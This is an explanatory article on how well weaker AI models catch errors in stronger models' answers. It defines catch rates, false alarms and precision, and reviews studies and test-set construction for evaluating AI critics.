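# Reliability of critiques and corrections produced by weaker AI models

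## What a weaker critic is asked to do, and why it might succeed

AI developers sometimes use a less capable language model to check the work of a more capable one. For example, a small model might check a larger model's solution to the problem of finding every real number x for which x² − 2x = 3x − 6. The larger model factors the left side into x(x − 2) in step 1, factors the right side into 3(x − 2) in step 2, divides both sides by x − 2 in step 3, and concludes that x = 3 in step 4. The small model correctly objects that step 3 is wrong because the division assumes that x is not 2, and x = 2 also solves the equation. Large models now rarely make mistakes on problems this easy, but the exchange takes much the same form when the solution is a forty-line proof and nobody available can tell whether the objection is correct.

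Training from human feedback works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) call the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate "scalable oversight", and propose model-written critiques as one way to help. If AI systems become more capable than all their supervisors, human or AI, every trusted critic will be weaker than the system it critiques, and its users will need to know how far to rely on it.

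### The jobs and the roles

The small model in the example decided that the solution was wrong and explained the error. It could also have written a corrected solution. These are three separate tasks, and a model may do one well and another badly. Saunders and colleagues give each its own inputs and output. Deciding takes a question and an answer and returns yes or no. Critiquing takes the same inputs and returns text. Refining takes the question, the answer and the critique and returns a new answer. In their illustration, a model summarises a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game, and the refined summary adds Minecraft.

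On the critique task, their model had to produce an objection even to a perfect answer, so only its separate yes-or-no verdict could indicate whether the answer needed one. A prompt such as "find the mistake in this solution" likewise asks any model for an objection, even if the solution is correct.

A critic can also be asked to judge correctness at different levels of detail. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of model-written olympiad solutions that human experts marked step by step. It distinguishes between judging the whole solution, judging every step, and finding the first wrong step. Judging the whole solution is the most lenient test, because a critic that objected to step 2 of the algebra above, which is sound, would still get full credit for rejecting the solution.

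The models involved fill four roles. The generator writes the answer, the critic reports faults in it, the reviser corrects it, and the judge decides whether an answer is right, with or without a critique to read. Many papers use "verifier" for a model that returns only a verdict, which is equivalent to a judge without a critique or a critic that flags faults without explaining them. One model can fill several roles. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers, a weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it, so the generator and the reviser are the same model. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on all the tasks together, so their critic was exactly as strong as their generator.

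### What "weaker" means

A critic is weaker than a generator if it gets fewer questions right when both answer the same questions alone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give this a usable form. A model's pass rate on a question x is the probability that one sampled response ends in the correct answer:

p(x) = Pr[a(r) = y*(x)],

where a(r) is the final answer in response r and y*(x) is the correct one. The average over all questions is the model's accuracy. They estimate it from 64 responses per question, and they apply the same measure to the models that serve as verifiers by having each of them solve the problems itself.

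Parameter count is a poor measure of which model is weaker. A recent small model trained heavily on mathematics can outscore an older model several times its size, and the model that is better at mathematics may be worse at law or code. Saunders and colleagues used five pre-trained models that differed in training data, among other things, so they ranked the models by prediction error on a common dataset rather than by size.

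The capability gap is the difference between the two models' accuracies, in percentage points. Jin and colleagues report accuracies of 40.00% for Qwen3-1.7B and 71.67% for Qwen3-8B, two openly available models from Alibaba, on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The smaller model solved 24 problems and the larger solved 43, a gap of 31.67 points.

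The gap in accuracy doesn't show which problems each model solved. The weaker model's 24 successes might all be among the stronger model's 43, or they might include all 17 problems that the stronger model missed. The headroom is the share of questions that the weaker model gets right on its own and the stronger model gets wrong. For this pair, it could be anywhere from 0 to 17 problems out of 60, and finding the actual figure requires comparing the models' results question by question.

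### Why checking can be easier than solving

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a lot of trial division, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives similar examples, including sudoku, where a solver tries many candidates and a checker reads the finished grid once. Zhou and colleagues mention convex optimisation, where a "dual certificate" lets a checker confirm that a proposed solution is the best possible without repeating the search.

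*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) treats the asymmetry as very general and points to its formal counterpart in computer science, where most researchers believe that P and NP differ. Roughly, this means that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems but cannot quickly find them. 3-SAT, which Saunders and colleagues use as a toy task, would be one such problem. The generator gets a list of clauses, each of the form "a is true, or f is false, or e is true", and must set the variables so that every clause holds. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ possible settings, about a quadrillion. The critic only has to read down the list to find one clause that the proposed setting violates, and the judge only has to check that clause. The work gets easier at each stage, and the same seems to be true of much ordinary code review, where confirming a reported bug is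 usually easier than finding it.

A weaker critic might succeed partly because faults are local. One counterexample refutes a general claim, and one failing input shows that a program is wrong, even if the rest is correct. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, argues that writing a correct change to a codebase often takes a broad search, while falsifying a proposed change usually takes a few targeted checks. The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so this advantage comes from the task rather than from a stronger reviewer. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning in general. The generator must find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while the verifier is given the chain and checks whether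 each link holds.

This intuition is good, but it assumes the critic tests each step reliably. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently from step to step. A correct 20-step solution then passes with probability 0.98²⁰, about 67%, so the critic rejects about a third of such solutions and a larger share of longer ones.

Jin and colleagues ask even less of the critic. It must only suggest a direction for revision that does not mislead, such as pointing out a missing condition or a boundary case to check. It need not solve the task, supply the answer or find every error. In the algebra example, the small model could have written "check whether x − 2 can be zero" and left the rest to the larger model. Writing that requires knowing a general rule about division, but not solving the equation. The argument depends heavily on the reviser being able to finish the job once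 pointed in the right direction. Such a critique is much less useful to a person deciding whether to accept the answer as it stands.

### Where checking means solving again

In all the favourable cases, the answer includes the evidence needed to check it. A critic can multiply the factors, test the assignment against the clauses, or follow the steps of the proof. Many other answers lack such evidence. The final answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, and a critic that sees only "204" can do little except solve the problem itself. Wei gives the sum of two 900-digit numbers as a case where checking takes about as much work as solving, and fact-checking every statement in an essay as one where it takes more. A worked solution helps only if it shows the working at the point where the error lies. If a solution simply states "There are clearly 204 such arrangements", the critic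 has to count the arrangements to test the claim.

A critic in this position tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, as Zhou and colleagues observed in the verifiers they studied. If the smaller of the two Qwen models flagged every answer that differed from its own, it would object to at least 19 of the larger model's 43 correct answers, or 44%, because it solves only 24 problems itself. On the 17 problems where the larger model fails, the smaller one can supply the right answer only within the headroom. On the rest, it either makes the same mistake and stays silent or objects because it reached a different wrong answer. These bounds come from arithmetic, not from testing either model as a critic. Problems that defeat a strong model tend to be hard, so a weaker model that has to solve them again is least reliable on them.

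*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) makes the same point about facts: catching some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as answering correctly. Extra critics do not help if they share a blind spot, because they will all miss the errors inside it. New evidence, a tool or a formal check does help.

Even the failing input, which looks like the safest of the favourable cases, depends on a tool that can run the code. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the decisive errors in competitive programming, such as an integer overflow or a loop that runs once too often on an edge case, appear when the code runs, so a critic that can only read the code will miss them. Leike is optimistic, but he leaves open whether evaluating code is easier than writing it when the evaluator is not allowed to run it,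 which is a natural restriction if the code might be malicious. He also warns that a deliberately hidden fault may be far harder to find than an accidental one.

The critic is also at a disadvantage because it can show that a fault exists by pointing to it, but can't show that there are none, except in formal proofs and a few tasks like 3-SAT. If it reports no faults, that alone doesn't show whether it checked every step or understood none of them.

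### Counting catches and false alarms

The two arguments lead to different predictions about a given critic on a given task, and simple counts can be used to test which is right. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a critic that hasn't seen the correct answers flags 26 of the 100 as wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
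| Right answers | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags (14 of 20, or 70%). The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags (12 of 80, or 15%). Critique precision is the share of flags that point to a real error (14 of 26, or 54%). At this level, any flag on a wrong answer counts as pointing to a real error, even if the critique blames the wrong step. The first two rates are calculated within rows of the table and precision within a column, so precision also depends on how often the generator errs. Of the 74 answers the critic doesn't flag, 6 are wrong, so an unflagged answer has a 92% chance of being right, compared with 80% for all answers.

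None of the three measures means much alone. A critic that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%, but its precision is only 20%, the generator's error rate. A critic that flags 26 answers at random also has an expected precision of 20%. A flag is evidence of an error only if the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate.

Papers often treat a correct answer as the "positive" case. Zhou and colleagues use "true positive rate" for the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 85% in the table, and "true negative rate" for the catch rate, 70%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, here 77.5%. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean, here 76.8%. A critic that approves of everything scores 50% on balanced accuracy but zero on the harmonic mean.

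What a given precision is worth depends on who has to deal with the flags. A fluent objection to a correct answer takes time to refute, and if a model acts on it, the revision may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of showing a finding to an engineer as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

Suppose catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking any report takes 10, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes, through distraction and lost trust. Reports then save time on average if precision exceeds (10 + 20) / (60 + 20), or 37.5%. The critic in the table exceeds that threshold and saves about 13 minutes per flag, while the critic that flags everything loses 14. The threshold depends on the setting. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker during training,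 where automated checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, but they want a reviewer that interrupts people at work to err toward flagging too little.

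## Building a test set in which the errors are known

In the table of 100 answers, 20 were wrong by assumption. With real answers, somebody has to determine which ones are wrong, and a careless method can make a good critic look bad or a useless one look excellent.

### Natural and inserted errors

A natural error is one that a generator made while trying to answer a question. Testers collect natural errors by running the generator on many questions and labeling its answers, which takes more work when the generator is rarely wrong. If it errs on 5% of questions, testers need about 2,000 answers to get 100 wrong ones, and without an automatic grader, people have to read all 2,000.

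The alternative is to insert an error into a correct answer. Whoever inserts the error knows where it is, so labeling it takes almost no extra work, and the tester can choose its type and severity. Contractors inserted bugs by hand to test CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, but a model or a simple program can also insert errors. The risk is that inserted errors may not match those that occur naturally, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) warns about the types of error it inserts into research papers.

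Software testers faced this problem long before language models, because they insert bugs into programs to test bug-finding tools. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes how such bugs can be recognized as artificial, for example by a variable name that no person would choose or data flow that doesn't fit the rest of the program. Some tools insert bugs without checking that any input can trigger them, so a program labelled "buggy" may work correctly.

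*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared natural and inserted bugs in modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module, a faulty module written by a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and a copy of the correct module with one small change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models acted as critics. Each saw the specification and one module at a time, and could not run the code. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the inserted bug in 9 of 504. The catch rates were 94.4% and 98.2%, so a natural bug was about three times as likely to be missed. Mahmud suggests that this is because a swapped operator is one visible token out of place, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. He didn't measure how many of the designs the critics could write themselves. Several critics, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro,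 are probably much stronger than the models that wrote the faulty modules, so the gap might be wider for a weaker critic.

The average detection rate for inserted errors also depends on the mix of errors the designer chose. In *RPCBench*, described below, average detection ranged from 10.0% for the hardest group of inserted faults to 76.8% for the easiest, so changing the proportions could shift the overall average substantially.

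For reasoning problems, testers can keep natural and inserted errors separate with little extra work. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) uses some faulty solutions written by the model under test and others with errors inserted by a program. It cuts each solution short and measures whether the model corrects the mistake when it continues. On the model's own solutions, critic and author are the same, so there is no capability gap. The same design would work for a weaker critic, with natural errors used to calculate the headline rates and inserted errors used to test error types too rare to collect.

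### Deciding which answers are wrong

The cheapest way to label an answer is to have a program compare it with a known solution or run it against tests, but such programs are less reliable than they seem. In *VerifyBench* (2025), at least two people labelled each model answer. Measured against those labels, a grading program called math-verify averaged about 67% accuracy over four groups of answers, ranging from 51.6% to 85.6%. Zhou and colleagues used the same program but added a model as a second grader to identify correct answers that the program had rejected.

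A program that compares final answers also ignores the reasoning. If it checks the earlier algebra problem only for the roots 2 and 3, it will pass a solution that reached them by guessing. If a critic then correctly objects to the guess, the test set will record the objection as a false alarm.

When the reasoning matters, people have to read it to find the errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 generated the proofs in Hard2Verify, which cover 80 olympiad problems. Pandit and colleagues report that labeling 1,860 steps in 200 proofs took over 500 hours of human work, an average of more than two and a half hours per proof. Most of the annotators had advanced graduate training, worked with the official solutions, and had their labels checked in three rounds of review.

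Step labels also require a rule for steps that depend on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues count such steps as wrong. Under that rule, the algebra solution has two wrong steps, the division in step 3 and the conclusion in step 4. A critic that correctly explains only the division error would score 50% under this rule and 100% under one that counts only new mistakes.

A third method is to have an expert audit the critic's output, which doesn't require a complete set of labels in advance. This method suits long answers on specialist subjects, and the last part of this section describes one such audit.

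### Why correct answers belong in the set

A test set needs correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a critic that objects to everything would get a perfect score if every answer were wrong. On the full RTLReviewBench set of 114 faulty and 114 correct chip design modules, Mahmud found that GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%. A test on faulty modules alone would have ranked GPT-4.1 higher, even though it also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, compared with 1.8% for Haiku.

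Clean controls can also show that a model does not object indiscriminately. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models that recommend films, books, restaurants and the like notice, without being told to look, when a user's request rests on a false or missing premise. In one pair of requests, the listing for a restaurant shows Sunday hours from 07:00 to 14:30. In the valid request, the user asks whether it will be open on Sunday at 10:00. In the faulty one, the user says that it is closed on Sundays and asks for other suggestions.

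The control used 400 such pairs and eleven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, two DeepSeek-V4 models, four Qwen3.5 models and two older Llama 3.1 models. This gave 4,400 responses to valid requests and 4,400 to requests with planted faults. The models objected to 0.55% of the valid requests (24) and detected 49.45% of the planted faults (2,176), so nearly all the detections were genuine.

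These figures don't carry over directly to a critic of another model's work. The faults were in the user's request, so there was no generator in the usual sense and no capability gap to report. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the faulty requests and were also among the models tested. The instructions matter too, since the models in RPCBench were trying to help a user and let faults pass, while Mahmud's critics were told to give a verdict and mostly erred by raising false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.55% for a model that wasn't asked to criticise is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when it is asked.

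The correct answers used as controls should resemble the wrong answers in everything except correctness. Mahmud's correct modules were reference solutions from the source benchmark, while most of the faulty ones came from language models. His false-alarm rates were therefore measured on reference code and might differ on correct code written by the models. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by taking both right and wrong responses from the same generator, with four of each per problem where possible. Because each problem then has both kinds of response, the critic can't do well by learning that hard problems tend to have wrong answers.

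A half-and-half mix makes good use of a limited number of labels, but it distorts critique precision. If c is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and e the generator's error rate, then

precision = c·e / (c·e + f·(1 − e)).

The critic in the earlier table had a precision of 54%. Its precision would be 82% on a balanced test set and 20% with a generator that errs only 5% of the time. A tester who reports precision from a balanced set therefore has to recalculate it for the error rate expected in use.

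### Errors from the generator under supervision

Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of weak generators are easier to detect. A test set built from an old, weak generator will contain plenty of errors, but the catch rate measured on it will be too high for a stronger generator.

Pandit and colleagues found that a critic's score can fall by more than half on a harder test set. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score each step of a solution, on finding the first wrong step. It had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older collection of solutions from weak to middling generators, which was among the best results at the time. On Hard2Verify, where the generators are much stronger, it scored 37.3. (Both scores are the harmonic mean defined earlier.) The generators' strength can't account for the whole drop, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems, more proofs and stricter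 marking. Still, the ProcessBench score would have been a poor guide to how well this critic checks GPT-5's proofs.

A test set should contain answers from the generator that the critic will supervise, on the kind of question that generator will be asked, and with the same prompt and tools it will use. When a new generator replaces the old one, somebody has to collect and label new errors, because the old ones only measure how the critic performed on a model that no longer needs checking.

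### When the labels are wrong

The labels themselves also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI had cleaned up, has 500 programming tasks from real repositories, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. Three experts had reviewed each task before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make correct solutions fail.

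In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unspecified behaviour. The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find broken tests. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, about 16% of the benchmark is faulty.

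If the tests label a working solution to the diagram task as wrong, a critic that correctly approves it is scored as missing an error, while one that rejects it for an invented reason is scored as finding one. This kind of label noise favours critics that object a lot.

As generators improve, a larger share of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. Suppose the tests catch every real error but also reject 2% of correct answers. If the generator errs half the time, about 2% of the answers labelled wrong are right. If it errs 5% of the time, the share is 28%, and a perfect critic would have a measured catch rate of only 72%.

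Mahmud found this effect in his own data. Six of his original 120 "buggy" modules behaved like the reference and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for 59 of the twelve critics' 118 apparent misses. They also made the critics seem especially bad at catching one fine-tuned generator's bugs, with most missing 30–50% of them. Once he removed the six modules, nine of the twelve critics missed none.

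A label may be wrong if many different critics reject it, as all twelve of Mahmud's critics did when they approved one of the six modules. It makes sense to check disagreements first, but if testers correct labels only where a critic disagreed, that critic's score can only go up. They should also recheck a random sample of items where the critic and the label agreed.

OpenAI's audit also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or specific wording from the problem description, for at least some tasks. This is a problem for public test sets because a critic that has memorized the official fix can compare a solution with it, which it can't do with new code. OpenAI had recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited it for faulty tasks in a similar way.

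### Auditing without a full answer key

For many uses, nobody has labelled every answer, and doing so would take too much work. A medical answer may contain a dozen claims, so a few hundred questions can produce thousands. The practical approach is to check every claim the critic flagged, which is usually a short list, and a random sample of the claims it did not flag.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), the generator, GPT-5.4, answered from memory 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. The critic, GPT-4.1-mini (the paper's "verifier"), checked each claim in the answer against passages retrieved from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the critic had refuted, for up to three rounds. The study ran each question three times with each of four retrieval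 methods, for 1,920 runs in total. The paper calls GPT-5.4 the stronger model but does not measure the gap, and the critic had guideline text that the generator lacked.

The critic refuted 606 claims on its first pass, counting repeats across runs. The audit found that 284 of them contradicted the guidelines, while 235 were consistent with them, meaning the critic was wrong. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. Critique precision was 47%. It rises to 53% if the 37 version mismatches count as real errors, which is defensible because a doctor needs current advice. Testers should decide how to count such cases before they see the critic's results.

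The labels are slightly biased against the critic. A practising internist confirmed the claims that the audit had marked as real errors, but the paper reports no such check on the 235 marked as the critic's mistakes. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, also refuted 113 of those 235. If the second judge was right about all of them, precision would be 66%. That is an upper extreme, since two models can share a mistake.

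To estimate what the critic had missed, the team drew 300 claims the critic had accepted and asked GPT-5.4 to judge them again. The internist then reviewed 100 of the 300 without seeing either model's verdict. These included all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, because those were more likely to contain errors.

| Second judge's view | Claims in sample | Reviewed | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
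| Agreed with the critic | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Disputed the critic | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |

Five of the 100 reviewed claims were wrong, but 5% is too high an estimate, because disputed claims made up 11% of those reviewed and under 4% of the sample. Weighting each group by its size corrects for this:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%.

With so few errors the uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%.

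The critic in Masimov and colleagues' study accepted 14,274 claims, and a miss rate of 3.2% implies that about 452 of them were wrong. The critic caught 284 errors, which gives a catch rate of about 39%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 75%. This estimate is rough, partly because the sample left out claims that the critic had called unverifiable. Sampling the accepted claims is still worthwhile, because an audit of the flags alone would have measured precision but not the errors that no run flagged.

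The audit also followed the refuted claims through rewriting. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the critic refuted, of which 49 were wrong. The other 27 were what the paper calls phantom refutations, correct claims that the critic refuted and the generator rewrote unnecessarily. Anyone relying on the critic alone would have counted all 76 as errors. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors.

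The paper's main result is that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors the critic was still flagging at the end. By the paper's estimate, claims the critic accepted on the first pass would add about one wrong claim for every four answers, unless later rewrites removed them.

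## How many errors the critic catches and how many it invents

Suppose a critic catches 60% of wrong answers and falsely flags 20% of right ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers from a generator that is 60% accurate and 1,000 from one that is 95% accurate. In the last row, the generator is still 95% accurate but the critic catches only 40% of wrong answers, because better generators tend to make subtler errors.

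| Generator's accuracy | Catch rate | Wrong answers | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 400 | 240 | 120 | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| 95% | 40% | 50 | 20 | 190 | 9.5% |

The critic is identical in the top two rows. The better generator makes fewer errors for it to catch and gives it more right answers to flag by mistake, so most of its flags are now false. The earlier formula for precision is easier to read as odds:

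true flags / false flags = e/(1 − e) × c/f,

where e is the generator's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. The critic contributes only c/f, which is 3 in the top two rows. Tripling odds of 400 to 600 gives two true flags for every false one, but tripling odds of 50 to 950 still leaves more than six false flags for every true one. For half of its flags to be right with the better generator, the critic would need a ratio of 19. With a catch rate of 60%, that means a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

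*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) applies the same kind of odds calculation to the answers a critic accepts. The critic in the top two rows accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its acceptance doubles the odds that an answer is right. For the weaker generator, 60% of all answers are right, compared with 75% of accepted answers. For the better generator, the figures are 95% and 97.4%.

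A critic's catch rate and false-alarm rate vary with the question and the generator, but both calculations treat them as fixed for a given critic.

### Fifteen models as generators and critics

Zhou and colleagues measured these changes in the most detail. They used 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models answered 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks, of which 2,347 were mathematics problems, 1,196 tested college-level knowledge and 901 tested reasoning about short texts. Each model then acted as a critic of all 15, including itself. The critic was the weaker model in 105 of the 225 pairings.

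For each answer in the balanced samples described earlier, the critic received the question and the full solution but no reference answer. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. A question's difficulty was measured by its average pass rate across the models, so a question at 0.9 is easy and one at 0.2 is hard.

### Hard questions cause false alarms

The false-alarm rate fell steadily as questions got easier, for nearly every critic and in all three subject areas. The catch rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

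In one of the hardest questions, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match again, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution because its answer was different.

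Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for mistakes of this kind in GPT-4o's false alarms. It found one in 39.1% of the false alarms in the hard set, which leaves most of them unexplained. Some of the rest may be fair objections to bad reasoning that led to a right answer. These count as false alarms because the labels are based on final answers.

On hard text-reasoning questions, many critics did worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a critic solves the question itself and compares answers. Suppose the options are A, B and C, the right one is A, and the critic always chooses B. It rejects every correct answer. If the generator's wrong answers split evenly between B and C, the critic accepts half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. The effect is much weaker with ten options, and it disappears in open-ended mathematics, where two models rarely reach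 the same wrong answer by chance.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues don't give an overall capability gap between the two Qwen models, but on one group of hard problems Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. Both catch rates cover only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't simply a result of the stronger generator failing on harder problems.

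False alarms became rarer as generators got stronger. Most critics accepted over 70% of right answers from any generator, and nearly 100% from the strongest ones. The table at the start of this section may therefore understate precision, since it held the false alarm rate at 20%. If a critic catches 17% of errors and falsely flags 2% of right answers (an assumed figure), its precision with a 95% accurate generator is 31%, more than double the 14% in the table. But it flags only about 28 of every 1,000 answers and misses 83% of the errors, so a weaker critic of this kind does more harm by missing errors than by inventing them.

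In one problem, the same critic caught a weak generator's error and missed a strong generator's. The task was to find the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which happens in 26 of 36 cases. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the odd sums and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and calculated 26/36 itself. GPT-4o forgot that both people could pick 2 and answered 25/36, in a solution with no contradictions. Qwen2.5-72B checked that solution line by line but followed its reasoning, repeated the omission and approved it, even though it could solve the problem itself.

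Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. Fewer of the wrong answers from stronger generators had any of these flaws. The decline in catch rates persisted when they changed the critic's prompt and when they repeated the mathematics tests with Qwen3-235B. It also persisted, though it seems to have been milder, when they let two Qwen3 models reason at length before the verdict.

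*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found much the same with other models. Three models judged answers and their justifications from seven generators. Three of the generators had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other four, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, were much larger. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate generators tended to be among the hardest to judge, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to judge. The same raters judged every generator, so the result concerns the answers rather than any particular gap between rater and generator.

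### The critic's own ability matters most on middling questions

Averaged over all questions, the models that solved more problems were also better critics, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looks different when the questions are split by difficulty. The table gives approximate figures from Zhou and colleagues for mathematics, averaged over weaker and stronger generators.

| Average pass rate of the questions | Share the critic solves alone | Balanced accuracy as a critic |
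|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B 40%, Qwen3-32B 60% | 70% for both |
| 0.4–0.5 (medium) | One model 50%, Qwen3-32B 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 0.9–1.0 (very easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both nearly 100% | About 10 points apart |

On hard questions, 20 extra points of solving ability did not make models better critics. At medium difficulty, critics improved steadily with their own solving ability (the correlation was above 0.9), but 30 extra points of solving ability came with only about 5 points of balanced accuracy. On very easy questions, nearly every decent model can find the answer, so solving ability no longer separates good critics from bad ones. Good critics differ there in being able to spot a subtle error in someone else's solution, which Qwen2.5-72B failed to do on the problem about primes.

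Someone choosing among weaker critics should be careful with ordinary benchmark scores, because a strong generator makes most of its errors on hard questions, where the scores were least informative in these tests.

### How much better the accepted answers are

A critic's two rates and the generator's accuracy can be combined into one figure. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define a critic's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers. With a for the generator's accuracy,

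gain = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c)] − a.

The gains in the three rows of the opening table are 15, 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points. If the generator is already 95% accurate, even a perfect critic can add at most 5 points.

The measure suits a system that asks the generator to try again until the critic accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran such a system with 144 generator-critic pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and the pairs with higher calculated gains tended to improve more in practice. A false alarm in this system only triggers another attempt, so the measure is little help in judging a critic whose flags go to people.

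The formula can also overstate the improvement because it pools all questions. Suppose the generator gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time, and the critic is the one from the start, which catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. Across both questions, 67% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points over the generator's 50%. But a system that must answer both questions will be right 95% of the time on the easy one and 18% on the hard one, an average of 56% and a gain of only 6 points. The pooled figure is higher partly because filtering discards more answers to the hard question. The formula is safer for ranking critics than for predicting how accurate a system will become.

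Zhou and colleagues calculated a similar gain for each question and used it to compare GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker critic. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest questions, on the hardest ones and with strong generators. Neither critic helped much in those cases, with gains of about 10 points or less in mathematics, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the weaker critic is good enough. There was little to fix on easy questions. On hard ones, neither critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones very well, and with strong generators, both missed most of the errors. On the text-reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did, though still fewer than half.

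The gains were largest when a strong critic checked a fairly weak generator. With GPT-4o as critic, Gemma2-9B's deficit against Gemma2-27B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems fell from 10.3 points to 2.5. The critic was the stronger model here, so this result shouldn't count as evidence for weaker critics.

### The same model, the same family or another family

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on how closely the critic and the generator are related. Their main comparison used 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1) on nine benchmarks. Critics gained least on their own answers, somewhat more on answers from other models in their family, and most on answers from other families. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their family, but slightly fewer from other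 families.

Similarity between the critic and the generator seems to explain part of this. The study represented each model's solutions as vectors and measured how close they were. The closer a critic's solutions were to the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers the critic accepted, as one would expect if related models share errors. This was true even when the two models came from different families.

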